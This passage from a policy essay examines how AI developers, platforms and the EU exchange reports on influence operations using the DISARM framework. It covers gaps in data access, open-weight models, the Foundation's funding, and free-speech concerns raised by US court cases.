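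*Sharing Is Caring*, a study of why companies rarely share cybersecurity threat information openly, draws on almost ten years of data. It finds that unhelpful perceptions, such as exaggerated worries about confidentiality, matter more than market factors such as free-riding. If the same is true of influence operations, agreeing clearly on which report fields are safe to share could achieve more than a subsidy. But the study also concludes that no single company may be able to break the cycle of not sharing, so somebody has to get several to start at once.

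Companies may also fear bad publicity, because a developer that reports 20 operations can look worse than a rival that never searched for any. Regulators and journalists could reduce this problem by asking each developer how it looks for influence operations before comparing the number of operations each reports.

### Content and models that investigators can't see

Even willing participants can only share what they see. In 2025, 88% of the content the EEAS recorded was on X, partly because X's data is easier to get. The EEAS says most major platforms restrict the data investigators need to assess the scale of manipulation. A network on a more closed platform could be as large as one on X and not appear in the EEAS figures.

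X, where the EEAS finds most of its material, is also the best-known platform to have left the Code, so it is missing from the main European forum for exchanging reports. The fake accounts in Anthropic's French and Malaysian cases were on X too. X suspends accounts that others expose and must still obey the Digital Services Act, but it no longer has to report under the Code on what it shares or receives.

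Researchers' access to platform data is getting worse in some ways and better in others. Democracy Reporting International found that platforms cut their commitments to help researchers from 82 to 39. But the Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a legal right to request data from the largest platforms, including data that isn't public. The Commission has also fined X €120 million under the Act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, as EU DisinfoLab reported.

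Models that operators run on their own computers are a harder problem. If the operator in Kenya had downloaded an open-weight model, whose files anyone can copy and run, there would be no account to ban and no prompts for an investigator to read, so neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could pass on a tip. The Chinese operation in OpenAI's February report already used local models.

For such operations, a shared report has to come from platforms, researchers or leaked documents. DISARM is still useful because an analyst can code fake accounts and copied articles without knowing which model the operators used. The fields on AI use will mostly be "unknown".

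If developers' bans pushed operators towards local models, the number of cases that developers report would fall even if the number of operations stayed the same, and readers could easily mistake the fall for success. A platform's count of AI-made content wouldn't fall for this reason, although it will miss a lot of AI-written text.

### Who maintains DISARM

The arrangement relies on a list that a small organisation maintains. In its application to join the Code, the DISARM Foundation wrote that it had "limited resourcing to dedicate" and could best help by contributing its knowledge of techniques. The Foundation's *Report March 2026* (2026), its first under the Code, consists of one paragraph about what the Foundation is. It does not cover the signatories' list of techniques, whether the Foundation proposed any changes or how many meetings it attended.

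The Foundation's lack of staff probably explains many of the list's flaws, such as duplicate entries and changing identifiers. One or two full-time editors could likely fix most of these within a year. Blaming the Foundation would be unfair, because it gives the list away and the organisations that depend on the list are much richer.

The EEAS is an obvious funder for DISARM because it uses the vocabulary for every incident it records. But if it were the only funder, critics could reasonably ask whether the EU decides what counts as manipulation. AI developers would have the opposite conflict of interest, since they might prefer vague codes for what their models did. Several funders with no veto over individual techniques would be better than one. The Foundation already has some help from Alliance4Europe (A4E), which calls itself a "leading partner" in DISARM's development.

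If the Foundation closed, DISARM's licence would let others carry on with a copy. But two or three groups might each continue their own version, and T0085.001 could slowly come to mean different things in each. Having a large organisation run DISARM wouldn't remove the risk of losing support. In April 2025 MITRE nearly lost the US government contract for its list of software vulnerabilities, which security teams around the world rely on.

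### Could governments use an exchange to remove lawful speech?

Governments in most democracies can't simply order a platform to delete an opinion. Critics of these exchanges worry that governments can get the same result by sending the platform a list of posts, which it removes because the sender also regulates it, without any court reviewing the decision. FIMI is mostly legal behaviour, so much of what governments report through such an exchange will be lawful. Technical-looking codes could also make a political request appear neutral.

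This worry led to several lawsuits in the US. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued the federal government in 2022, arguing that officials had pressured platforms into removing lawful posts about Covid-19 and elections. A judge restricted the officials' contacts with platforms in July 2023, and an appeals court upheld a narrower version of the order. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. The majority held that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they hadn't shown that the government, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the restrictions on them. The Court therefore didn't decide whether the contacts were lawful. The dissenters thought that one plaintiff did have standing and that officials had coerced Facebook.

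A month earlier, in *NRA v. Vullo*, all nine justices had agreed that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech. Officials may still try to persuade them, and outsiders often find it difficult to tell persuasion from coercion.

Another case, closer to DISARM, began in December 2023, when Texas and two conservative news sites, The Daily Wire and The Federalist, sued the State Department over the Global Engagement Center's support for companies that rate the reliability of news outlets. The Center's opponents in Congress made similar accusations before its mandate lapsed. Researchers have also come under pressure. Stanford University cut back its Internet Observatory in 2024 after lawsuits and congressional inquiries into its work on election rumours.

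Defenders of the exchanges reply first that the exchanges cover behaviour, not opinions. The network that Meta removed in Poland criticised the mayor of Warsaw and promoted the Law and Justice party. Meta writes that it takes down such networks for their behaviour, not for what they post, so a genuine supporter of the party could have published the same posts. The Code's preamble also recognises the importance of allowing anonymous accounts.

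This reply is good but incomplete. Someone still chooses which networks to investigate, and an agency that investigated only its critics' fake accounts could code every case accurately and still be biased. Some DISARM codes also depend on the message. An analyst could apply T0075 Dismiss to an openly published article that calls criticism of China unfair. EDMO BELUX's five cases include Children's Health Defense Europe, a branch of an American anti-vaccination group that Robert F. Kennedy Jr. used to chair. The branch campaigns under its own name, but analysts can enter such a case in the software as easily as a network of fake accounts.

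An exchange could deal with this by requiring each record to have at least one code for deception about identity or origin, such as T0143.002 Fabricated Persona or T0129.009 Remove Post Origins, with evidence attached. This would exclude openly published opinions, however false or unpopular. It would also exclude some harmful material that state broadcasters publish under their own names, which seems an acceptable tradeoff.

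The second reply is that when a government sends a record to a platform, both could publish that fact, the record's codes and the platform's decision, after a delay long enough to protect the investigation. The public could then see how often platforms refuse. Even the basic figures are missing at present. Meta's report, for example, does not give the number of actions that resulted from sharing, which is one of the first things a critic would need to know.

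The third is independent oversight. The yearly audits under the Digital Services Act are a start, but the platforms pay the auditors, who check whether a company kept its commitments, not whether it removed the right accounts. A separate panel could review a random sample of the records that governments send. Suppose it checked 100 out of 2,000 and found that 5 were about real people who had deceived nobody. The best estimate for all 2,000 would be 100 such records, with a plausible range of about 30 to 230. This estimate is imprecise, but much better than the anecdotes both sides now rely on.

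Governments can also misuse their influence to discourage investigations. In December 2025 the US accused five Europeans of censorship and barred them from entering the country. They included a former EU commissioner and the heads of groups that study online hate and disinformation. Euronews' *EU diplomatic arm under fire for bowing to US over disinformation* (2026) reported in October that critics accused the EEAS of giving in to American pressure over a conference. In the European Partnership for Democracy's *Civil society calls on the European Parliament to condemn pressures on #Disinfo2026* (2026), campaigners asked the Parliament to support free debate and urged EU institutions to resist such pressure.

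Developers and platforms therefore need a way to exchange reports that doesn't go through a government. The Kenyan tweets praised a serving minister, and the operators in the Malaysia case tried to inflate the prime minister's view counts while seeking a contract with the national communications regulator. Neither government would have had much reason to report an operation that made it look good. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't need anyone's permission to act on the Kenyan case.
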